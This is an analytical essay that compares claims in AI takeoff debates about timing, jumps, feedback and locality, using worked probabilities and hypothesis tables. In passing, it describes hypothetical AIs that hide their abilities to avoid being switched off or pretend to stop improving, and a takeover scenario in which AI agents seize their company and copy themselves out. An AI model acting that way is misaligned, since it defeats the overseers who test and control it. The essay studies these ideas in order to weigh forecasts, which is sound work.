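Although the claim about copied brains compares two dates, its role in the debate was to describe the kind of AI that firms would be competing with, rather than its timing. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and Alexander thinks this makes Hanson's position less relevant. It certainly counts against Hanson's forecast of the route to AI. But the argument that ideas leak doesn't depend on that forecast, since it applies to any technology that people can copy.

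Hanson's speed claim concerns the growth of the whole economy once the new era has begun, while Yudkowsky's concerns the time between two levels of AI ability, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, which few people would call slow. A reader who knew only Alexander's description of Hanson as expecting a gradual change over decades would probably place him closer to today's sceptics than he belongs.

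Hanson and Yudkowsky did half of the hold-one-fixed test themselves. In his opening post, Hanson listed points on which they seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. He said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

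Two people could agree on "within a century" and still expect dates eighty years apart. But a closer agreement would probably have changed little. If Hanson and Yudkowsky had both named 2060, Hanson could still have argued that ideas leak, and Yudkowsky that a self-improving AI would advance faster than its ideas leaked.

Hanson's "largest disagreement" combines three partly connected claims, about a jump, speed and locality. A project with a three-month lead pulls away from its rivals only if AI improves a great deal in three months. Smooth growth can achieve this without a jump if it is steep enough. Hanson could have accepted everything Yudkowsky said about feedback and still opposed the motion in 2011 if he thought rivals would copy each improvement within days.

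### Yudkowsky and Christiano

By 2021 Christiano was the leading defender of gradual takeoff, though not a very confident one. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling in one year without first doubling over four years, and 10–20% to something like the more extreme world Yudkowsky expected.

Christiano argues that if many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, somebody will make the worse version first. This doesn't apply to the evolution of humans from apes, an apparent counterexample, because evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales jump, but only because the managers had neglected an obvious source of profit for years. AI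 companies want useful AI and look for easy gains, so they shouldn't overlook gains of that size. Likewise, Christiano wasn't much troubled by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly beat the best human Go players, because too few people had been working on Go to produce the intermediate programs first. He expected fewer such surprises once investors were putting trillions of dollars into AI.

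Yudkowsky's best evidence was the same step from apes to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but the first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal and the second led to spaceships and nuclear weapons. Evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains can also design nuclear plants. So in at least one case, a small change in design produced many abilities together. Yudkowsky granted that AI developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for general usefulness. He objected that Christiano was treating this difference as a reason to expect a smooth curve, when it shows only that AI might develop differently.

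Yudkowsky's objection seems fair, but the example of apes is a single case, and Alexander was persuaded that it deserves little weight. He also applied the relative pace of animal evolution to AI, a comparison he calls forced. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are 1.4% of the 500 million since complex animals appeared, and 1.4% of the history of AI since 1955 is about a year.

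| Claim | Made by | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker AI will come first and have nearly as large an effect | Christiano | Jump |
| Heavy investment fills the gaps that allowed past surprises | Christiano | Jump |
| World output will double in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Speed |
| AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it | Christiano | Feedback |
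| Small changes in design can unlock many abilities at once | Yudkowsky | Jump |
| Mediocre self-improvement could become great within a month or an hour | Yudkowsky | Feedback (doubtful) |
| Regulation will keep useful AI out of the economy until it is too late to matter | Yudkowsky | Speed (doubtful) |
| A capable AI may hide its abilities until it can win | Yudkowsky | Jump (doubtful) |
| AI has more than a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Timing |

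The claim about a month or an hour is as much about speed as about feedback. The one about regulation could also count as a claim about timing, because regulators delay particular products. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky seriously thinks the world could end before self-driving cars go on general sale. But Yudkowsky used the point to argue that the economy would give no warning, which is a claim about what the years before superintelligence look like.

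The claim about hidden abilities is harder to label. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. If it expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, its best plan is to seem stuck for a year. Its real ability rises smoothly that year, while its measured ability stays flat and then leaps. Whether this counts as a jump depends on whether the label refers to real or measured ability.

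Alexander calls the disagreements about regulation and hidden abilities contingent, because they would exist even if Christiano were right that the underlying progress is smooth. This distinction is useful in a key assumptions check. If governments approved AI products quickly and developers could reliably measure what their systems can do, Yudkowsky would lose two of his reasons for expecting no warning, but his argument about apes would not be affected.

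The table omits locality because Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it less directly. Christiano's picture implies that companies, governments and markets share control of the outcome, whereas in Yudkowsky's a single project may get there first and face no competition. *thomas larsen's shortform* counts "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the field's bad concepts because they are so unclear. Splitting them into five labels helps, but the table's doubtful entries show that some claims belong under more than one.

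### What remains when the date is agreed

Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had both accepted in 2021 that AI would be able to do all the work of AI researchers in 2035. Christiano would still have expected several years of upheaval before then, as AI sped up research more and more, while Yudkowsky would still have expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until everyone died. They would still have disagreed about every claim in the table except the one about the Olympiad.

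Their argument about whether a slower takeoff means faster progress would mostly disappear, because it came from different assumptions about when superintelligence becomes possible.

The other half of the test is to hold the kind of takeoff fixed and ask about dates, and neither debate contains much evidence on this. In a February 2022 post, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, but Yudkowsky gave no comparable figure. They may have disagreed about timing as well.

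Their practical disagreement doesn't depend on the date either. If takeoff came in 2060 rather than 2035, both men would have more time, but on Christiano's view the better approach would still be to learn from weaker systems, and on Yudkowsky's, researchers would still need a finished theory of AI safety before they could test it.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked directly, they spent most of the conversation looking for predictions about the next five years on which they disagreed, and found it very hard. As Alexander puts it, Christiano expected everything to grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky expected the same until we suddenly die. Almost anything they could observe before then would be consistent with both views.

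### The Olympiad bet

They eventually settled on predicting whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests. The stake was reputation. Christiano suggested that if AI won gold, Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit, meaning people should shift their trust towards him by a factor of two.

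AI won gold at the last opportunity. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, which is five perfect solutions at seven points each. It failed on the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's 4% event didn't happen. (Alexander describes the bet as being about gold "before 2025". On that wording Yudkowsky would have lost.)

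Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought the result unlikely, just less so than Christiano. Someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much on questions of this sort, but it isn't obvious how similar forecasting takeoff is to forecasting an Olympiad result. Alexander admitted he hadn't worked out how the bet connected to the rest of the debate, and advised updating "a little" towards Yudkowsky if AI won.

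The result is much more useful because Christiano had said in advance what he would conclude from it. If AI won gold, he thought he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. His reason for the second change was that such an early win would suggest progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on the steady growth of models.

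These figures show how diagnostic Christiano thought the result would be. If gold had an 8% chance overall, and he would give a fast takeoff 50% after seeing it, then his probabilities of gold under each kind of takeoff must have been about

P(gold | fast) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 13%

P(gold | slow) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 6%

Gold was therefore a little more than twice as likely with a fast takeoff as without one. The change from 25% to 40% implies that gold was exactly twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not. By Christiano's estimates, the result is about equally strong evidence about when takeoff comes and what kind of change it is.

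The way AI reached gold suggests that the part about nature is too strong. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 within the contest's time limits. The improvement was fast and came years earlier than forecasters had expected, but it doesn't look like a leap without precursors. Christiano had said he wouldn't be surprised by a silver medal, so the path from silver to gold fits his general picture fairly well, even though he got the date wrong.

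His view of takeoff may also have shifted partly because he changed his mind about when transformative AI would arrive, if he thought, like Anna, that fast takeoffs tend to come early. To find out, one would have to ask him how much the medal would change his view of takeoff if he already knew the arrival date.

So the result is good evidence about timing but weak evidence about jumps. It isn't evidence about feedback, because the contest didn't test whether AI could improve AI. It slightly favours Christiano on locality, since OpenAI reached the same standard in the same month.

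### Whether expectations of continuity can change

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for why the debate made so little progress. Kulveit argues that many disagreements about AI safety come from people's deep expectations about whether the world changes continuously or in sudden steps. These expectations come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science, and have more to do with how someone thinks than with any particular fact about AI. Single observations therefore hardly change them, and clever people can usually reinterpret an awkward result to fit.

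Kulveit says that assumptions about continuity mostly don't lead to strong predictions about when AGI will arrive. They do affect what safety work seems worth doing. Suppose a laboratory regularly tests a model for deception while training it. If ability grows continuously, the model should be bad at deception before it is good at it, so the laboratory gets a warning and a chance to experiment. If ability jumps, the first model that deceives may already be too good at it to be caught. Someone could expect continuity in one respect and a jump in another, but Kulveit finds that people tend to expect the same thing in every respect. This would explain why the claims about jumps, feedback and locality are so often made together.

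The 2021 debate gives Kulveit some support. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a plain case of discontinuous progress, while Christiano saw it as what happens in a neglected field. In early November 2021, Yudkowsky said that a new program that learned Atari games, if the reports were true, flatly falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. The following February, Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

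Kulveit's own evidence is weaker. Kulveit cites the lack of progress between Christiano's 2018 essay and the 2021 debate, despite years of discussion, but a commenter doubted that Christiano and Yudkowsky had talked about takeoff speeds in between. Other people did change their minds. After the debate, forecasters on Metaculus put the probability that output would double over four years before it doubled over one year at 69%, down about four points. In an informal survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). These readers may have had weaker expectations to begin with, or they may not have heard Yudkowsky's arguments before.

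Christiano's statement about the Olympiad is harder to reconcile with Kulveit's claim. He was prepared to go from 30% to 50% on one observation, which is a large change for someone who had spent years defending continuity. He could move that far because he had never been very sure.

Someone's view can resist evidence because they started with a low probability or because they consider the evidence weak, and the two can look the same from outside. Suppose Nadia and Piotr both give a fast takeoff a 5% chance. Nadia thinks each surprising AI result is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast, while Piotr can explain such results away and thinks each is only 1.1 times as likely. After one surprise, Nadia is at 10% and Piotr at 5.5%, and an observer might well describe both as stubborn. After five independent surprises, Nadia is at about 63% and Piotr at about 8%. Piotr would need 31 surprises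 to get past 50%.

Analysts using a structured technique can tell them apart by asking each for two numbers: how likely they thought a fast takeoff was at the start, and how much more likely each result would be if they were wrong. Asking only exposes the difference, but if they write down the second number before the result comes in, as Christiano did, they will find it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards. Heuer and Pherson recommend setting thresholds for indicators in advance for the same reason. The technique can therefore commit people to changing a deep expectation as well as expose it. It can't supply the observations, though, and a view that predicts steady growth until the last month offers few.

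People debating takeoff can replace the question with one they find easier to discuss. A commenter on Kulveit's post imagined a new algorithm that trains from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, with no break in the capability curve, and asked what practical difference continuity would make. Kulveit replied that the developers could watch the curve and stop the training. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level. Others thought the important question was whether the change would be too fast for people to respond.

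That last suggestion turns a dispute about continuity into a comparison between how long AI takes to go from harmless to dangerous and how long a laboratory takes to notice and shut it down. A laboratory can at least measure its own response time by running drills. If it needs three weeks to halt a training run, a smooth takeoff lasting one week is as bad for it as a jump. Two people with opposite instincts about continuity could agree on that and then argue about whether takeoff will last one week or fifty. Their instincts would probably still influence their answers, but they would be estimating a quantity and could say what would change their estimates.

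### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

In a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that AI itself would speed up AI progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). In the interview with Patel that followed, he gave his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, provided developers don't slow down. Less than five years earlier, he had given transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. The milestones aren't identical, but superintelligence is if anything the more demanding one, so his timeline has shortened a great deal.

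Christiano's forecast is about what AI would be able to do, and his estimate that it will actually take over is lower. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when a system gains some ability, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when human decisions stop mattering. Reports of Christiano's forecast could easily confuse these.

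His account of how it would happen has changed much less. He told Patel that his main short-term worry was the automation of AI development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of work going into AI research. The 2018 essay describes the same loop, in which AI that slightly speeds up AI development comes before AI that greatly speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016. That is one reader's impression, but Christiano also says that he is generally very happy with many of his past predictions, which suggests that he hasn't adopted the opposing view.

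When Christiano says there is very little chance that the transition will look "smooth", he is talking about how well the world copes. He says this while explaining that developers will probably have to slow the process down, and that a great deal will go wrong if superintelligence comes within a year. Progress can be continuous and still be disastrous for the people living through it, so the remark doesn't show that he now expects a jump.

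Christiano's view on locality may have changed somewhat. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises his scenario, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built them, copies itself out and takes over the infrastructure of the internet before overthrowing the US government. This starts inside one company, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to one in which many firms and governments share control. But Christiano also fears that China could steal the most advanced models, which would spread the technology to more projects. He may not think a takeoff would usually go this way, since he was describing how a takeover could happen.

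We can't tell from the one-in-three figure whether he now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely by his old test, but the figure does limit the possible answers. World output doubles about every 25 years, so it grows by about 12% in four. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027 and output then doubles within a year, no four-year doubling will have come first, so takeoff will have been fast.

Suppose Christiano thinks takeoff would be fast in 80% of the cases where superintelligence arrives within a year. Those cases alone give a fast takeoff a probability of 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. To stay at his earlier 30% overall, he would have to give a fast takeoff only about a 5% chance if superintelligence comes later. That would be strange, so his probability of a fast takeoff has probably gone up.

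He could avoid this conclusion if he expected the economy to lag years behind superintelligence. That idea isn't absurd, and part of the interview is about why AI revenue growth is slowing when METR has found that AI progress doubled. But he would have to give up much of the 2018 argument, in which slightly weaker AI transforms the economy before superintelligence exists. Either way, although he seems to have changed his mind only about dates, he can no longer hold all of his earlier views about the kind of takeoff to expect. His test requires four years of upheaval, and he now forecasts a one-in-three chance that there isn't time for them.

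## The debates of 2025 and 2026 taken apart

Two accounts of AI's future published in April 2025 have framed much of the argument since. "AI 2027" described an intelligence explosion in 2027, and "AI as Normal Technology" argued that people should treat AI much as they have treated electricity. Much of their disagreement is about what kind of change AI will bring rather than when it will come, though readers often take them for an early forecast and a late one.

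### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. The forecast is a story about an invented company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. In Kokotajlo's summary of the plot for Lawfare, companies automate AI research in 2027, which causes an intelligence explosion.

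The title of AI 2027 misled many people about when the team expected strong AGI. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later because they also thought it might take much longer. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. So they were more confident about what would happen than about when it would happen.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%. The best AI scored 74.5% on a well-known coding test in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

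In the story, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and lasts 12 months. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months and last about 18, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Measurements support the later start but not the longer takeoff, because nobody has observed any of the takeoff yet. Progress could be slower than in the story until AI does its own research, and just as fast afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They separately give median estimates of its length, about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland.

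One quantity they graded, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, has more to do with the nature of takeoff. It was behind the story's pace, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Someone has to turn a model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century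 technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When the release of GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers became more sympathetic to this view. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers had misunderstood it and that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

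The *AI 2027* team have often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write such scenarios because they think human choices will decide between very different futures, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They are more specific about the limits of AI's abilities, predicting, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, replied that there is no reason evolution would have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training, which improve, rather than on biology.

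The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. The first three concern what kind of change AI will bring and the last three concern what to do about it, but none gives a date for AGI.

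### The evidence in a crossed table

An analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) table with one column for *AI 2027* and one for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology would be misleading. *AI 2027* combines a date with a kind of takeoff, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mean their framework to hold whenever the capabilities arrive. Evidence that AGI is far off would therefore count against *AI 2027* without supporting the normal technology view.

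Crossing the hypotheses avoids this. In the table below, "soon" means that AI can do all the work of AI researchers by the end of 2030. "Abrupt" means that the world economy is growing by at least 15% a year within five years of that point, whenever it comes. These definitions differ from the earlier ones because Narayanan and Kapoor care about effects on society rather than about superintelligence. *AI 2027* belongs under "soon, abrupt". Normal technology covers both gradual columns. But Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, which puts them mainly under "late, gradual". As before, C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

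| Evidence | Soon, abrupt | Soon, gradual | Late, abrupt | Late, gradual | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches top scores on one benchmark after another | C | C | C | C | No |
| AI agents still fail at some simple everyday tasks | C | C | C | C | No |
| Progress in 2025 ran at 65–75% of the pace in *AI 2027* | C | C | C | C | No |
| Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as before | C | C | C | C | No |
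| Early AI tools had little effect on jobs | C | C | C | C | No |
| AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026 | C | C | I | I | Yes, of timing |
| Electricity took decades to make factories more productive | C or I | C | C or I | C | Disputed, of nature |
| Number of inconsistencies | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 | |

Most of the evidence people argue about doesn't distinguish between any of the columns. The slow spread of AI through the economy is one example. Sarma and colleagues cite a study that found minimal effects on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. This result fits the normal technology view, but the *AI 2027* team would have predicted it too, because they also expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists.

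The row on the pace of progress is about timing, but it doesn't separate "soon" from "late", because progress at 65% of the pace would still bring the automation of AI research before the end of 2030. If "soon" meant by the end of 2027, the same evidence would count against both "soon" columns. Whether evidence helps distinguish "soon" from "late" therefore depends on the cutoff date the analyst chooses.

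The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares it with the average for 2021–2025 and adds that AI can't yet design its own successor. Both kinds of takeoff would begin with more code, so I have marked the row as consistent with all four hypotheses. Someone who expects an explosion might see the start of a feedback loop here, but such readings skip several steps, which Narayanan lists in a September 2026 note on another set of Anthropic's figures. He argues that handing tasks to AI isn't the same as automating them, that automating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that even automating the whole process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an explosion. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, he points out, but they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off.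 METR's finding that AI itself probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is better evidence of feedback, because it concerns progress rather than output.

Only the mathematics row is clearly diagnostic. Williams mentions two Millennium Prize results from 2026: a computer-checked proof by AI, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude. These are much easier to explain if AI will be able to do all AI research by 2030 than if it won't. But this assumes that AI research resembles mathematics. A critic of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that a mathematician can check a proof, whereas an AI researcher first has to find a measure of general intelligence that a system can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that such measures exist, including how well a model predicts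 text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. I find this reasonable for much of AI research, though success on such a measure might not carry over to everything people want AI to do. Someone who sides with the critic should change both entries of I to C, which would leave the table with no evidence about timing.

The two teams would fill in the electricity row of the table differently. Factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as strong evidence about how any powerful technology spreads, so for them it counts against an abrupt change. Their opponents can accept the same history but deny that it applies, because electricity couldn't reorganise a factory by itself and strong AGI perhaps could. "Soon, gradual" ranks first alone on Narayanan and Kapoor's reading and ties with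 "soon, abrupt" on their opponents' reading. Few people associate "soon, gradual" with either team.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who debate whether AGI will transform society disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and less about the technologies themselves. This describes the last row well, but they also call such disagreements subjective, which seems too strong. Whether an AI system can remove the obstacles to its own adoption is a fact about the system, even if nobody can observe it until someone builds one.

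### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with both teams. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement, five of them mainly predictions and six about policy.

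Three of the table rows that don't distinguish between the views also appear in the statement. Both teams thought it possible that AI would beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well, but faster and cheaper. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptical and concerned forecasters also expected similar things for the next few years.

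All five also made some predictions that now look doubtful. They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, AI made such a discovery less than a year after they published the statement. That gives both teams reason to expect later milestones sooner, but it doesn't favour either team, since both made the same mistake.

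The teams also agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, things won't be normal at all. This looks like the test of holding one question fixed, in this case timing. Once the teams assume that strong AGI arrives soon, they no longer disagree about what happens next, so their disagreement appears to have been about timing.

I don't think that follows. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it has to learn from use in the real world, and this limits how fast it can improve. An early arrival would mean that they had been wrong about how AGI develops, and they say so. Suppose Hana is 90% sure of this theory. If the theory is right, she gives strong AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2035, and if it is wrong, 60%. Should it arrive by then, her confidence in the theory would fall to

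(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 23%

Hana would then expect upheaval, as *AI 2027* does, but only because AGI's early arrival would have changed her mind about what AGI is.

The test works better with a milestone that assumes less. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the work of AI researchers inside one company, with no assumption about other jobs. *AI 2027* predicts that an explosion of capability would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the AI system, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent it. The two sides disagree even when the date is fixed, so this part of the dispute is about the nature of takeoff. Before applying the test to a milestone like "strong AGI", analysts should check whether its definition already assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

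Self-improvement has moved closer to being a crux for both teams. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was a crux for Alexander but not for them, and that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, though they had also admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In the September note, he expects people to keep the jobs that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, even once AI does every task that can be specified that well. But he also identifies fully autonomous self-improvement as the point where people could lose control, and recommends regulating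 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle ground between the two views. They argue that each is a coherent picture of how technology affects society, and that mixing them may produce a position that contradicts itself. If nothing between the views made sense, there would be only one disagreement, and two corners of the crossed table would be empty. But their own thesis, that effects will be gradual even if capabilities arrive quickly, seems to belong in one of those corners, "soon, gradual". They also note that people can consistently accept their argument about the economy while rejecting the one about safety.

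The *AI 2027* team changed their dates over this period but not their picture of takeoff. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. All three still expected progress to be continuous and to accelerate dramatically once AI had fully automated AI research. A year later, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

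### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has disagreed with Kokotajlo about dates for years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalls a dialogue from November 2023 in which Cotra expected AGI to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo did, and Erdil expected it to take about three times as long as Cotra did. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does in around 2045.

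*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Patel expected a debate, but the two agreed on a lot. According to Patel, their main disagreement was over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

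The headline figures combine both questions, since

P(explosion before 2029) = P(explosion ever) × P(before 2029 | explosion ever)

Very different pairs of beliefs would produce the same two forecasts:

| If they agree on... | Kokotajlo's other number | Erdil's other number | The gap is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 0.6 chance that an explosion ever happens | at least 0.83 that it comes before 2029, if it happens | 0.33 | Timing |
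| a 0.8 chance that it comes before 2029, if it happens | at least 0.63 that it ever happens | 0.25 | Nature |

In the first row, both men expect the same kind of change, but Erdil expects it later. In the second, both think an explosion will come soon or not at all, and Erdil thinks it probably won't come. A government deciding whether to prepare for an explosion in the 2030s would need to know which row is closer to the truth, because Erdil gives an explosion after 2028 a 40% chance in the first row and only 5% in the second.

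Their opening remarks support the second row. Erdil said the main difference between them was how much each believes in a software-only singularity, which he said might bring ten years' worth of progress in six months. For that to happen, the loop has to continue through many factors of ten before it fizzles out, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. This is a claim about feedback, but he then gave the singularity a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years, which is a claim about timing.

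Kokotajlo separated the parts more clearly. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, but allowed that it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he said, progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot. Suppose he gives full automation before 2029 a 75% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, an explosion must have at least a 67% chance once AI research is automated. If Erdil accepted the same 75%, his overall 20% would imply only a 27% chance of an explosion after automation. If he instead accepted the 67%, he would have to give automation before 2029 only a 30% chance. The first seems closer to his view, because he named the loop as the main difference rather than the date of automation, but he may well disagree with Kokotajlo about both.

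His median of 2040 seems to show a disagreement about timing, but some of it comes from his doubt about the loop. An explosion before 2029 would almost certainly lead to full automation by 2040. If Erdil gives that explosion 20%, only 30 points of his 50% for full automation by 2040 are left for all the other ways of getting there. Without an early explosion, his chance of full automation by 2040 is therefore

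(0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 37.5%

So his median in that case is later than 2040. He expects full automation either very soon or some time after 2040, which a single date doesn't show.

One could find out how much of the gap is about timing by asking Kokotajlo when he would expect full automation if software progress did not sustain itself. If he said the 2040s, his disagreement with Erdil would be almost entirely about whether software progress sustains itself. If he said 2032, they would disagree about timing as well.

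Two weeks earlier, Patel (2026) had set out his own view as two separate claims in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The first is that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. The second is that automating AI research will compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

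Kokotajlo and Erdil didn't consider the difference between their probabilities huge. They agreed that either figure was high enough that the world needs a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty with it. Another important crux was whether AI systems that far outnumber and outthink people will treat them well, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Agreeing on the date and speed of takeoff wouldn't settle either question.

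### Other ways of dividing the dispute

Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments address only speed and scale. That fits Erdil, who describes the same loop as Kokotajlo but doubts it would run as far. It fits Narayanan less well, although Williams counts him among the responsible sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute where self-improvement would lead as well as its speed. They don't think it would produce superintelligence, which they call incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

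Sarma and colleagues name three cruxes. One of them, the capability crux, is whether present methods will be enough, and it affects what kind of change takeoff is as well as its timing. They describe one sceptical position, that present systems can neither become AGI nor invent the methods that would lead to it. Anyone who holds this view should expect AGI later and should also expect no explosion until people have found the new methods themselves.

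Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team mainly over the diffusion crux, which is how fast existing capabilities change the economy. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle it bit by bit, because one would see fast adoption and weak economic effects early in either a slow or a fast transformation.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly over the takeoff crux, which is how quickly capabilities grow after AI reaches human level. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three answers: gradual, rapid, and a "persistent bottleneck", in which a decade or more might pass between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence. Given his doubts, Erdil is closest to the third answer.

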